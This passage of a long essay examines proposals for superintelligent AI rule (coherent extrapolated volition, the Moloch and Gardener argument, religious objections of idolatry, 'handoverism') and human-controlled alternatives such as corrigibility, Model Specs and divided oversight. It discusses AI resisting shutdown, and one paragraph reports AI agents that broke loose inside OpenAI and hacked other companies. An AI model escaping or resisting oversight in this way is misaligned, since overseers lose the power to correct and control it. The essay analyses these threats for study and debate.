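Here the checks before launch might work. A judge or programmer who saw a forecast that 20 per cent of humanity would lose its vote would have a clear reason to stop the launch. Afterwards it would be too late, because once the 80 per cent had rewritten the procedure to exclude the others, they alone would control the escape hatch and any later vote. If four fifths of those remaining then excluded one fifth each time, only about 11 per cent of humanity would still have a say after ten rounds (0.8¹⁰), and a large majority of those entitled to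 a say would have approved every round. Nothing suggests that people would keep doing this, but none of the checks after launch would stop them. If the majority instead made the 20 per cent selfish, soon nobody would want to object.

A minority could do this too. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales everyone's preferences so that they vary by the same amount, and then adds them. Bob cares about only one outcome, so the AI has to magnify that preference enormously to make his preferences vary as much as other people's. With a million possible outcomes, his favourite would score about 1,000 units above all the others. A person who liked half of the outcomes and disliked the other half would have a gap of only 2 between the halves, so Bob could outvote nearly 500 such people.

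CEV does not use this formula. But Yudkowsky wants strong wishes to count for more than weak ones, so somebody has to decide how many weak wishes equal one strong one. If the programmers set that rate badly, even a large majority might have no way to change it.

### Whether a lasting veto would put the programmers in charge

Yudkowsky opposes writing in a bill of rights, which seems the natural protection against such a majority. When Christian Rovner pressed him on this, Yudkowsky replied that he could see no way to remove the danger "that does not constitute taking over the world". He tests his plans by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to write in the rights they believed in, so he concludes that he must not write in his own. He argues that either humanity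 or the programmers must decide, and that programmers may properly add at most a Last Judge with an off switch.

A strong argument against a list of rights is that a well-meaning team in 1800 might have permanently protected the property of slaveholders.

The argument for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is much weaker against a lasting veto, which settles who may stop the machine but not what is right. Suppose the programmers let living adults shut the system down at any time by a two-thirds vote. They would be choosing that rule for everyone, but under CEV they also choose what "knew more" and "thought faster" mean. Under either plan the programmers pick a procedure and humanity supplies the answer, though with the veto the answer comes from living people rather than from a humanity that the AI predicts. The veto also passes the terrorist test. If al-Qaeda were about to launch a superintelligence,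 nearly everyone would want the public to be able to shut it down, and al-Qaeda would presumably want the same of Yudkowsky's.

There are better objections to a veto than the one Yudkowsky gives. Voters might panic, shut down a good AI, and die when somebody else built a worse one. A majority could steer the AI by threatening to shut it down unless it granted them favours. An AI that understood everybody very well might be able to win any referendum it liked without breaking a rule. A two-thirds vote would also not help the libertarians, or the 20 per cent whom the other 80 had shut out. And the builders would need to solve the hard problem of making an AI that did not resist being switched off. These are reasons to design a veto carefully, and perhaps to doubt that one would work, but none of them shows that it would put the programmers in charge.

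Yudkowsky thinks that the bill of rights he expects from the initial dynamic's successor might bind every later system forever, even if people changed their minds. So he would let extrapolated humanity impose a permanent restriction in the machine's first moments, though he would not let programmers do so. Locke would have rejected the restriction in either case, because he thought that no person or society can hand over its own preservation to somebody else's absolute will. Even a unanimous vote could not sign away the right to resist. By that standard, a sovereign AI that left living people no veto would have no authority over them, even though it would still be running.

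## Those who accept the word "god", and the objection of idolatry

Yudkowsky says twice that his machine would not be a god, but some people who want such a machine are happy to use the word. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that something like a cruel god already rules us and that we should replace it with a better one. His blog, Slate Star Codex, had many readers among people who worry about AI.

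### Moloch and the Gardener

In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* for whatever makes modern cities so cruel, and Alexander uses it for competition that nobody controls. He doesn't believe in a literal demon, but he thinks that describing this competition as if it were a person makes it easier to see that no person is in charge.

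One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each one costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If n farms are polluting, a farm's monthly profit is

1,000 − n without a filter

700 − n with one

When everybody filters, each farm makes $700. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he makes $999 while his neighbours make $699. Every owner has the same reason to switch off his filter, whatever the others do, and once they all do, they make nothing.

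Arms races follow the same pattern, in which someone gains an advantage by sacrificing something everyone values, the others have to do the same, and they all end up level again without it. Another of Alexander's examples is about rats on a crowded island. The rats that give up art to spend more time looking for food leave more descendants, until no rat makes art.

He thinks four things have kept this process from ruining us: spare resources, physical limits, the need for firms to please customers and politicians to please voters, and coordination through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer its workers tolerable conditions only until someone invents a robot that picks coffee.

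Political remedies don't satisfy him. An absolute monarch might stand above the competition, but "then you risk Stalin". (Real monarchs don't stand above it, since they depend on generals and courtiers who can replace them.) A well-run country that shut out the rest of the world would eventually lose to foreign armies or firms. So he wants "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He thinks a superintelligence could do this, because it might get so far ahead that no rival could ever challenge it.

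Alexander puts all this in religious terms. He writes that people will soon "lift something to Heaven", and that it could be Moloch or something on our side. His candidate is Elua, a god of flowers and free love whom he borrows from a series of fantasy novels and treats as the god of everything human. He doesn't explain how a Gardener would find out what human values are. CEV is one proposal for doing that.

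### The God who would have stepped in

Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) begins with the idea that there is no rescuer. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembers what it was like to have "some higher authority to appeal to". As a child he assumed that God would intervene if something was horrible enough, though he didn't expect God to fetch him lemonade from the refrigerator. Long after he stopped believing in God, he noticed he still felt that things could not turn out really badly.

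He invented a thought experiment to rid himself of this. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and in principle its patterns could be complex enough to include conscious beings. If someone ran it on a computer and the beings suffered, an omnipresent God could reach into the machine and save them. But even God could not change the mathematical fact of what follows from a given starting grid and these rules. The rules do not protect innocent people, so if they produce a Genghis Khan who murders a million people and lives happily, nothing prevents it.

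Yudkowsky thinks terrible things can happen in our universe with "nowhere to appeal the verdict". He adds that many atheists still treat something as sacred, such as democracy or technology, and trust it never to lead to anything truly dreadful.

The essay ends with the hope that people might "build some guardrails and put down some padding", so that a child could still burn a finger but would never get run over by a car. He compares the good God of his childhood with a Friendly AI, since neither would have to grant every request. In effect, he wants people to build the limit on horror that he once expected God to provide.

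### From "no one protects us" to "we must build a protector"

Put together, the two essays give roughly this argument:

1. Nothing in nature guarantees that what we value will survive.
2. Uncontrolled competition destroys what we value, because it rewards whoever gives it up for more power.
3. Technology is weakening the things that hold competition in check.
4. A superintelligence could end the competition for good.
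5. So we should build one that shares our values and let it rule.

The first premise is very probably true, but it implies almost nothing about what to build. Climbers on a mountain with no rescue service can carry better ropes, go in groups or stay at home. Yudkowsky himself advises people in an unprotected universe to wear a seatbelt and buy health insurance, among other precautions, and neither of these requires creating something with the power to overrule people.

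The case for a ruler therefore depends on competition being as destructive as Alexander believes. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that he is too pessimistic and suggests that niceness can win if people are, say, 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. That would not be enough in the fish lake example. Suppose an owner cares 5 per cent as much about a neighbour's dollar as about his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other 999 owners $1 each. Their combined loss matters to him about as much as losing $50 himself, so he still switches it off. He would leave the filter on only if he cared at least roughly 30 per cent as much about a neighbour's dollar as about his own.

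But the owners could inspect each other's filters, or ask the government to make filters compulsory, which Alexander considers an easy solution. A regulator would need power only over filters. Alexander would answer that regulators and governments also compete, for votes or territory, so each needs a larger authority above it until one authority covers everything. At most, this shows how widely the highest authority must reach. An authority that covered the whole world could still deal with only a few dangerous technologies.

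There is also some doubt about whether kindness loses. In Alexander's fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a goddess shows the beehive and the family to animals made only to kill, consume, multiply and conquer, and the animals long for them. Beehives and families also survive well, so competition may preserve some of what we love because it is useful. Hanson, in *Earth: A Status Report*, went further and replied that competition on the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for rot in big systems. A Gardener with no rivals would lack that cure.

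The second premise also weakens the conclusion. If competition rewards whoever sacrifices other values for power, it should reward AI developers who skip safety checks. A team that spends three extra years making sure its machine has human values will lose to one that doesn't. So the more accurate Alexander is about competition, the less likely the first superintelligence is to be his Gardener. He says avoiding disaster would take an extraordinary effort, but on his own account, much of that effort would have to go into slowing the race before anyone could safely choose a winner.

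Yudkowsky's warning about sacred things also applies to an AI built to protect humanity. Physics doesn't prevent a well-meant superintelligence from going permanently wrong, just as it didn't prevent Genghis Khan from being happy. Yudkowsky is aware of this, and calls building such a mind an adult's problem that humanity has to face while it is still a child. But *Beyond the Reach of God* should make readers less willing to trust anyone who offers to build a guardian for the universe.

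### Deep atheism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the outlook behind this argument in a series of essays called *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He calls it *deep atheism*, which combines disbelief in God with a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself. A deep atheist doesn't expect the universe to look after us, or a machine to be good just because it is clever. Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky as his model of a deep atheist, and thinks Alexander's fear of Moloch goes deeper still because it extends the mistrust to evolution and free markets.

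Carlsmith finds much of this convincing and shares the fear of AI. But he worries that someone who trusts nothing outside himself may want to control all of it, and to become God or "as God-like as possible". For example, Yudkowsky has said that saving humanity would take an act about as drastic as burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He adds that he doesn't advocate this and that the example slightly overstates the power required. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

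Superintelligence also seems to remove the usual reasons for restraint. People distrust central planners because planners know too little, but a superintelligence might know enough. Similarly, a politician might stand aside for Lincoln because Lincoln is wiser. If both could become as wise as possible, they would differ only in what they cared about, and each would trust his own values more.

Carlsmith thinks a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture also blurs the difference between us and the machines we fear. In that version, every agent is a set of goals plus some amount of power, and every sufficiently clever agent would like to rule the universe. The only thing wrong with the paperclip machine seeking power is then that it would use the power to make paperclips. Carlsmith objects that this picture leaves out much of what people have learned from tyrants. If we hear that Bob is seeking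 power, we are suspicious of him before we know what he wants it for, and we have developed individual rights and checks and balances for much the same reason.

He doesn't claim that deep atheists must become tyrants. Accepting power that came with no ethical problems is very different from "actively trying to become dictator". Many goals also give an agent little reason to rule. Someone who wants a comfortable house gains a lot from the first million dollars and hardly anything from the thousandth galaxy.

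In his next essay, on Hanson's criticisms of AI fears, Carlsmith considers control over future people. If human values drifted so far over ten generations that our descendants' world seemed worthless to us, caring about the future would seem to require steering our descendants too. He asks whether that would be "playing too much God, or too-Stalin". As a first test, he imagines asking the ancient Greeks whether, on reflection, they were glad not to have made our values more Greek. If Aristotle would have rejected slavery once someone explained what was wrong with it, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

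CEV would pass this test if it worked. An AI running it in ancient Athens might have freed the slaves, but it would still have controlled Athens.

Carlsmith's analysis is useful as a check on consistency, but it doesn't refute the argument for a protector, since people who crave control can be right that somebody needs to take it. Someone who distrusts nature, markets, evolution and intelligence has no obvious reason to be less wary of the Gardener, or of the people who offer to install it.

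Alexander expected an accusation of hubris. He thinks the real hubris is expecting God to care about you or bargain with you, whereas removing God from the picture is at least "an actionable strategy". But an actionable strategy can still be hubristic.

### Gods who make progress

Some religious believers see no rivalry between God and the machine. The Mormon transhumanist Cannon points out that some theologies describe "progressing gods", who do not have every perfection from the start. If gods develop, then people who try to become more powerful and better are not taking anyone's place. Cannon also bets that something like transhumanism or Mormonism will outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation", because myths motivate people who would otherwise do nothing. He may be right, but a myth could motivate people to build a superintelligence whether or not it was safe.

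### The Vatican on idols

The Catholic Church considers it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, applies this objection to AI, observing that some people turn to it for meaning as society loses touch with the transcendent. The note says AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI speaks or seems to. It also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the objects he worships, since he has life and they never have.

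The Vatican then adds that people would really be worshipping humanity itself, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". Yudkowsky is most confident in the defense that CEV's decisions would come from human minds and not from an external god. On the Vatican's account, that would make the machine a better example of an idol. Feuerbach had accused Christians of worshipping humanity under another name, and the Church makes a similar accusation against people who look to AI for salvation.

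Alexander comes close to admitting to idolatry. He writes that other gods get placated until we are strong enough to fight them, but "Elua gets worshipped". Elua stands for art, love and the other things humans value, so this is almost exactly the worship of humanity that the Vatican describes. His tone is playful, so it would be unwise to read the line as a statement of belief.

*Antiqua et nova* allows that AI can serve humanity and the common good, and it does not condemn powerful AI as such. It also says that the danger to humanity's survival, which some AI researchers have raised, "demands serious attention", although it considers misuse by malicious people more pressing. So a Catholic can accept everything the Vatican says about idols and still fear an AI that would destroy humanity to make paperclips. This position is more careful than that of Thelot, who uses a resemblance to prophecy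 as a reason to worry less.

The Church returned to the subject in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests a comparison between AI and the factory, which threatened people's dignity even though nobody worshipped it.

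### Whether idolatry requires worship

Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), a Catholic commentary on the note, defines idolatry as the worship of a false god or gods. By that definition, a machine is an idol only if someone worships it, and CEV does not require anyone to do so.

The note's idea of substitution is broader, and it has biblical support. One of the passages the note cites is the beginning of Exodus 32, where the Israelites make the golden calf. Moses has been up the mountain for a long time, and the people don't know what has become of him, so they ask Aaron to make them gods who will go before them. They want someone to lead them, and the sacrifices come afterwards. Their request is much like the step from having no protector to building one.

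Still, relying on something people have made can't be idolatry in itself. Priests don't object when a diabetic trusts her life to an insulin pump. But she can ask a doctor whether the pump is working, and she doesn't ask the pump how she ought to live. The note warns about people who treat AI as a greater "Other" with which to share their responsibilities. It quotes the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". On this view, people could make an idol of a machine without praying to it, by letting it settle questions they ought to answer themselves.

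Even this broader objection would not make everyone who lived under a sovereign AI an idolater. Early Christians lived under Roman emperors and paid their taxes, but refused to sacrifice to them. A Christian under CEV could likewise tolerate the background rules, think some of them wrong, and still regard God as the only final judge. The objection would apply to someone who decided that whatever the AI allowed must be right, even if that person never took part in formal worship.

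Whether the charge of idolatry applies to the builders depends on what they think they are doing. A team that wanted a machine to take over the burden of deciding what is good would be much closer to Aaron, who made the golden calf, than a team that started CEV reluctantly because a worse machine was about to kill everyone. Both teams might run the same code. So the charge can't establish that building the machine is wrong regardless of motive, unless one adds that nobody may make a thing with that much power over human life. *Antiqua et nova* comes close to adding this when it insists that only human beings can be morally responsible, but it doesn't draw that conclusion about superintelligence.

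### Gebru and Torres on the machine god

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object on secular grounds to the wish to build a machine god. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the drive towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) came out of a group of related movements, which the acronym in the title stands for: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to Anglo-American eugenics and think that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in them. They also think that talk of benefiting humanity helps companies escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

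The charge of eugenics fits CEV poorly. Eugenicists ranked people and wanted fewer of those at the bottom, while CEV takes account of everyone alive, including people its programmers might despise. Gebru and Torres have a better case against how such a machine would be built. A small and unrepresentative group would decide what "knew more" meant for several billion people, and good intentions would not make that group answerable to everyone else.

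Gebru and Torres's engineering objection is even stronger. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres would have researchers build systems for defined tasks instead. A sovereign AI is the extreme case, since its task would be to act well across the whole world for as long as it ran.

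These are reasons to think the project dangerous and unaccountable, and most of them would no longer apply if someone found a way to test such a machine and the public gained real control over its builders. An atheist who still thought the project wrong would need something like Berdyaev's point that people who leave their hardest decisions to a machine give up part of being adults, however well it decides. That is a real loss, but plenty of people would accept it in exchange for a cure for cancer, and it is hard to say they would wrong anybody by accepting it only for themselves.

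### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, directs the religious charge at people who want to hold AI back. Thiel is a Christian who wants more technology, and he has complained that transhumanists don't go far enough because they would transform people's bodies but not their souls. Erik Davis reported in *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (2025) that Thiel told interviewers a one-world state under the Antichrist is as great a danger as runaway AI or nuclear war. In Thiel's reading of biblical prophecy, the Antichrist gains power by promising "peace and safety". A world government that tried to keep that promise by controlling technology would need a gigantic surveillance system.

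Thiel developed the theme in private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. According to The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Critics have also accused Yudkowsky of building God. In 2004 he planned to start a Friendly AI before anyone else built a superintelligence, but by the time of the lectures he was calling for an international halt.

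Davis calls it "bonkers" to fear such a world state as much as nuclear weapons, but he agrees that it is hard to imagine a government strong enough to stop climate change without controls that someone could abuse. He also notes the irony that Thiel, who warns about surveillance, co-founded Palantir, which sells data systems to governments. That is a fair jab at Thiel, but his warning could still be right.

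Frightened people sometimes hand over powers that they can't later take back, and anyone who proposes to police AI worldwide should explain what would keep the police in check. But an agreement to limit the largest AI projects would need inspectors, much as agreements on nuclear material do, and governments could withdraw from it. Even a tyrannical world state would need human officials to obey it, whereas a sovereign AI would not, so such a machine seems a far better candidate than Greta Thunberg for the ruler in Thiel's prophecy.

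## Whether designs under human control escape the charge

A sovereign AI could ignore the people it ruled, but most of the companies now trying to build superintelligence say they want a machine that people can overrule. Such a machine would have to be corrigible, meaning it would let its human operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. The operators could stop it even if it predicted that, on reflection, they would want it to continue.

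### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky no longer recommends starting with CEV. He writes on his later page about the idea that if human-level AI is twenty years away or less, builders would be wiser to start with a Task AGI, a general AI that does one limited job. That job would be fairly simple and would remove the immediate danger of extinction. Everyone in the project would have agreed beforehand to try CEV next.

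He went further in a note he added in 2023. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, in which everybody bargains over the future and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Score an empty future as 0, a heaven as 1 and the hell as −100. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect

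0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is worse than nothing. They would do better to let the 1 per cent have all the world's resources in return for not building the hell. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who might miss this, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV. He added that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" anyway, even with a long time to think. The builders of CEV could easily avoid this particular bargaining rule, but the next flaw might be one that nobody had noticed.

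In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had already contrasted the two kinds of machine. A CEV-style sovereign needs exactly the right goal because it will not let anyone stop it, and he thought this far out of reach on a first try. A corrigible AI can have a somewhat wrong goal, but it has to let people stop it, and almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to prevent that. He compared making a machine accept being stopped to training a system on arithmetic and then getting it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He considered corrigibility less hopeless than CEV, but still likely to end in everyone's death. He also warned that someone who confuses the two approaches solves neither problem, because they excuse a machine's bad goals on the grounds that people can correct it, and its resistance to correction on the grounds that its goals are good.

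By 2025 he wanted nobody to try either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, called for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument, compares the proposed enforcement to nuclear non-proliferation treaties, with inspectors accounting for every data centre. The reviewer accepts that people could not contain a superintelligence that had long-term goals of its own, but she thinks the book barely argues for its assumption that nobody could build one without such goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, says it is very likely that a superintelligence would pursue goals and that they would be the wrong ones.

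In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post published on the first anniversary of the book of the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recounted how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. These agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, and OpenAI fully intended to stay in charge of them.

### Who would still hand over control

In late 2026 people in the AI industry began arguing about "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Such an AI would be a sovereign AI, whether or not it ran CEV.

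Scott Alexander once wanted a Gardener over the universe, and he still seems to like the idea. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he has written that people should tell a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and benevolence, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

Others are merely resigned to AI rule. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent "AI God" to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote the essay, so the figure is probably a rough impression. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the expectation of AI rule a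 "silent consensus", which he says people share because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should often hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also recalled an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it. The phrase is odd because a god that stayed in its box would be what Bostrom calls an oracle, which only answers questions and doesn't rule.

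Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain under "legitimate democratic processes" and thinks greater efficiency would no more justify rule by AI than autocracy. He distinguishes letting an AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Williams does not believe the denial, but Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

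Amodei's distinction works for any one task, but many tasks together might amount to governing. If AIs drafted the laws, assessed taxes, ran the ports and decided which patients to treat first, they would be governing a country whose people had never voted for that. It would matter whether people could take the tasks back. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic program next week, but a country couldn't turn off the AI that ran its power grid if its engineers had forgotten how to run the grid themselves.

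### What developers and governments promise

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models will need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

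Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model takes away people's agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" or makes choices on society's behalf. This warning could serve as a reply to CEV. The model may tell users what they are likely to regret, but it must not treat a prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. Under this rule, it would tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, but give him box A if he insisted. It must also actively support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

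The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 relies more on character than on rules, but gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an order and refuse to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or escape to get its way. Anthropic expects to allow AIs more freedom as trust in them grows, but for now it wants to avoid giving them irrevocable power.

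Amodei (2026) also asks for laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes a plan to seek an international compact on human oversight and independent checks.

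If the companies keep these promises, their machines will not take God's place as moral judge, because a forecast of what people would want will not override what they say. People will also have someone to appeal to, though at present that is mostly the company that made the machine. The promises do less to secure consent, since people choose to use ChatGPT but nobody has asked the rest of the public whether OpenAI should build a superintelligence. They hardly affect the charge that the machine would have godlike power, because an obedient machine could be just as powerful as a disobedient one. People could also still make an idol of an obedient chatbot, for example by asking it every morning how to live.

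### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds final power | Who can appeal | If the designers erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sovereign running CEV | The AI, acting on its estimate of humanity's wishes | Nobody, to anyone outside the system | The error lasts unless the AI finds it |
| A corrigible superintelligence | Whoever can give it orders or shut it down | The operators, and anyone with legal or political power over them | The operators can correct it, if they notice and want to |
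| Many rival AIs | Nobody for certain; it shifts among owners, governments and perhaps the AIs | People who can turn to a rival, while the rivals stay roughly equal | Rivals may contain one faulty AI, but not a fault they share |
| No superintelligence | Governments, including those that enforce the ban | Citizens, through courts and elections where they have them | Governments can repeal a mistaken ban, but not bring back people it let die |

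If the worst people in the world took over the company that built the AI, a sovereign with the right goal would go on serving everyone, while a corrigible AI would start serving the new owners. But if the goal was slightly wrong, a decent company could repair the corrigible AI and not the sovereign. The choice therefore depends on whether you trust the design or the people giving the orders more. Yudkowsky's 2023 note is a reason not to trust the design much.

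The fourth arrangement avoids most of the charge, because there would be no machine to rule anyone. Mowshowitz thinks it is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as doomed as one. But it could also leave many people to die who might have been saved. About 60 million people die each year, so if a superintelligence would have prevented every death, a ten-year ban would result in 600 million deaths, or about 7 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the ban would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. It would easily do so on Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, but not on an optimist's. The real threshold is probably lower, since no machine could prevent every death from its first day.

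A ban also needs officials to enforce it, and someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured would have a serious complaint against them. But a court or a new government could overrule those officials.

### Whether obedience only moves the power

A common objection to corrigibility is that it only moves the godlike power from the machine to whoever gives it orders. Bostrom made a similar point about oracles and genies. The objection is right that corrigibility doesn't reduce the amount of power. In one respect, the result would be worse than rule by a tyrant who relies on human soldiers, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would never desert.

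It still matters who holds the power. Human operators have bodies, live in countries and depend on other people, so a court can order their arrest. But the order would be useful only if the court could act before the operators used the machine against it, so someone else must have authority over the machine from the start.

One way to arrange this is to make the machine obey a group of separate bodies. Suppose there are five, any three can give it an order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the hands of someone who would misuse it. If these chances are independent, the chance that a would-be tyrant gains control of at least three is

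10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single body. If one president appointed all five, most of this protection would disappear.

Anthropic's constitution adds a different safeguard. It asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd. A critic could object that the machine would still be partly sovereign, because it would judge which power is legitimate. But a soldier who refuses an order does not rule the country, and the machine could refuse to attack people while always agreeing to shut down.

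The main weakness of this safeguard is that operators can change a corrigible AI's goals. If it refuses an order, they could retrain it to comply and give the order again. The safeguard therefore works only if someone outside the company has to approve the retraining and can find out when it happens.

Better engineering would not supply this authority. The company with the best methods of oversight might still have no right to decide for everyone else, just as passengers have every reason to object to a hijacker who is an excellent pilot and has the aircraft completely under control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same issue about Amodei's first proposals in September by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

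Anthropic bases its claim to the final say over Claude on the responsibility that, according to its constitution, current laws and norms give it for the model, not on its own wisdom. Responsibility is a better basis, because if wisdom gave anyone the right to rule, a superintelligence would have a stronger claim than any company or parliament. People who defend human control because humans have better judgement will lose the argument as soon as the machine's judgement is better. They need to argue, as Amodei does of many cases, that people should stay in charge even when they would decide worse.

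Letting people make bad decisions is easiest to accept when the decisions affect only their own lives. It is harder when they kill other people, which is why supporters of handing more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. But even a strong case for letting machines drive doesn't justify giving them final authority, because a parliament can ban human drivers from motorways and later let them back.

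### Whether dividing power brings back competition

OpenAI has objected to concentrated control as well as to machine rule. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". In *AI*, Parekh (2026) points to an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued against a single superintelligence.

Zhou gives a more philosophical reason for keeping many powers. He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition to hand to a machine, and any permanent peace would have permanent losers. His claim about coherence goes too far, since CEV needs people to agree only on some things, such as not becoming paperclips. The point about permanent losers is stronger, and the 5 per cent of libertarians under CEV would be an example.

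The obvious objection to many rival AIs is that they would bring back the destructive competition that Alexander wanted a Gardener to end. Human control might be one of the first things lost. Suppose an AI needs one minute to work out each step of a plan and a person needs ten minutes to check it. An owner who stops checking gets the work done eleven times as fast. Competitors then have to stop checking too, much as the fish farmers had to switch off their filters. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who has noticed organisations handing more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals.

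A law could require every owner to check, so that no owner would be at a disadvantage for doing so. Inspectors would have to make sure that people read what they approved, which is difficult, but they would need no other power. Amodei's proposed speed limits are a rule of this kind. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose plan Mowshowitz describes, would use monitoring and well-behaved AIs to keep dangerous ones from getting too strong. According to Mowshowitz, this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

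Dividing power brings back competition, but competition under rules need not be ruinous. The rules must be in place before one AI or its owner can defeat all the others, because after such a defeat nobody would be left to enforce them. Even a stable balance might do little for ordinary people. Medieval barons often kept one another in check, but peasants still had to obey the baron who owned the land.

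### A temporary step

A corrigible superintelligence might be acceptable for a few years if it got humanity past the immediate danger. Its supporters disagree about what should follow. On Yudkowsky's CEV page, the next step is a sovereign, so the corrigible machine would serve only until the sovereign was built. Others might want to use it to enforce a ban on superintelligence and then switch it off.

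The Romans had a temporary office of this kind. In an emergency they appointed a dictator, normally for no more than six months, and for a long time the dictators stepped down. Most commanded armies, but their soldiers were loyal first to Rome. Julius Caesar, whose soldiers were loyal to him, became dictator for life.

An end date in a corrigible AI's code would be similarly weak if the operators could edit the code. It would be safer for the machine's authority to lapse unless a body other than the operators renewed it. Yudkowsky suggests that people agree now on commitments, or on checks and balances, so that whoever runs the project later still pursues CEV. These would hold the builders to their shared plan, but they could protect other people only if the public had a share in the checks.

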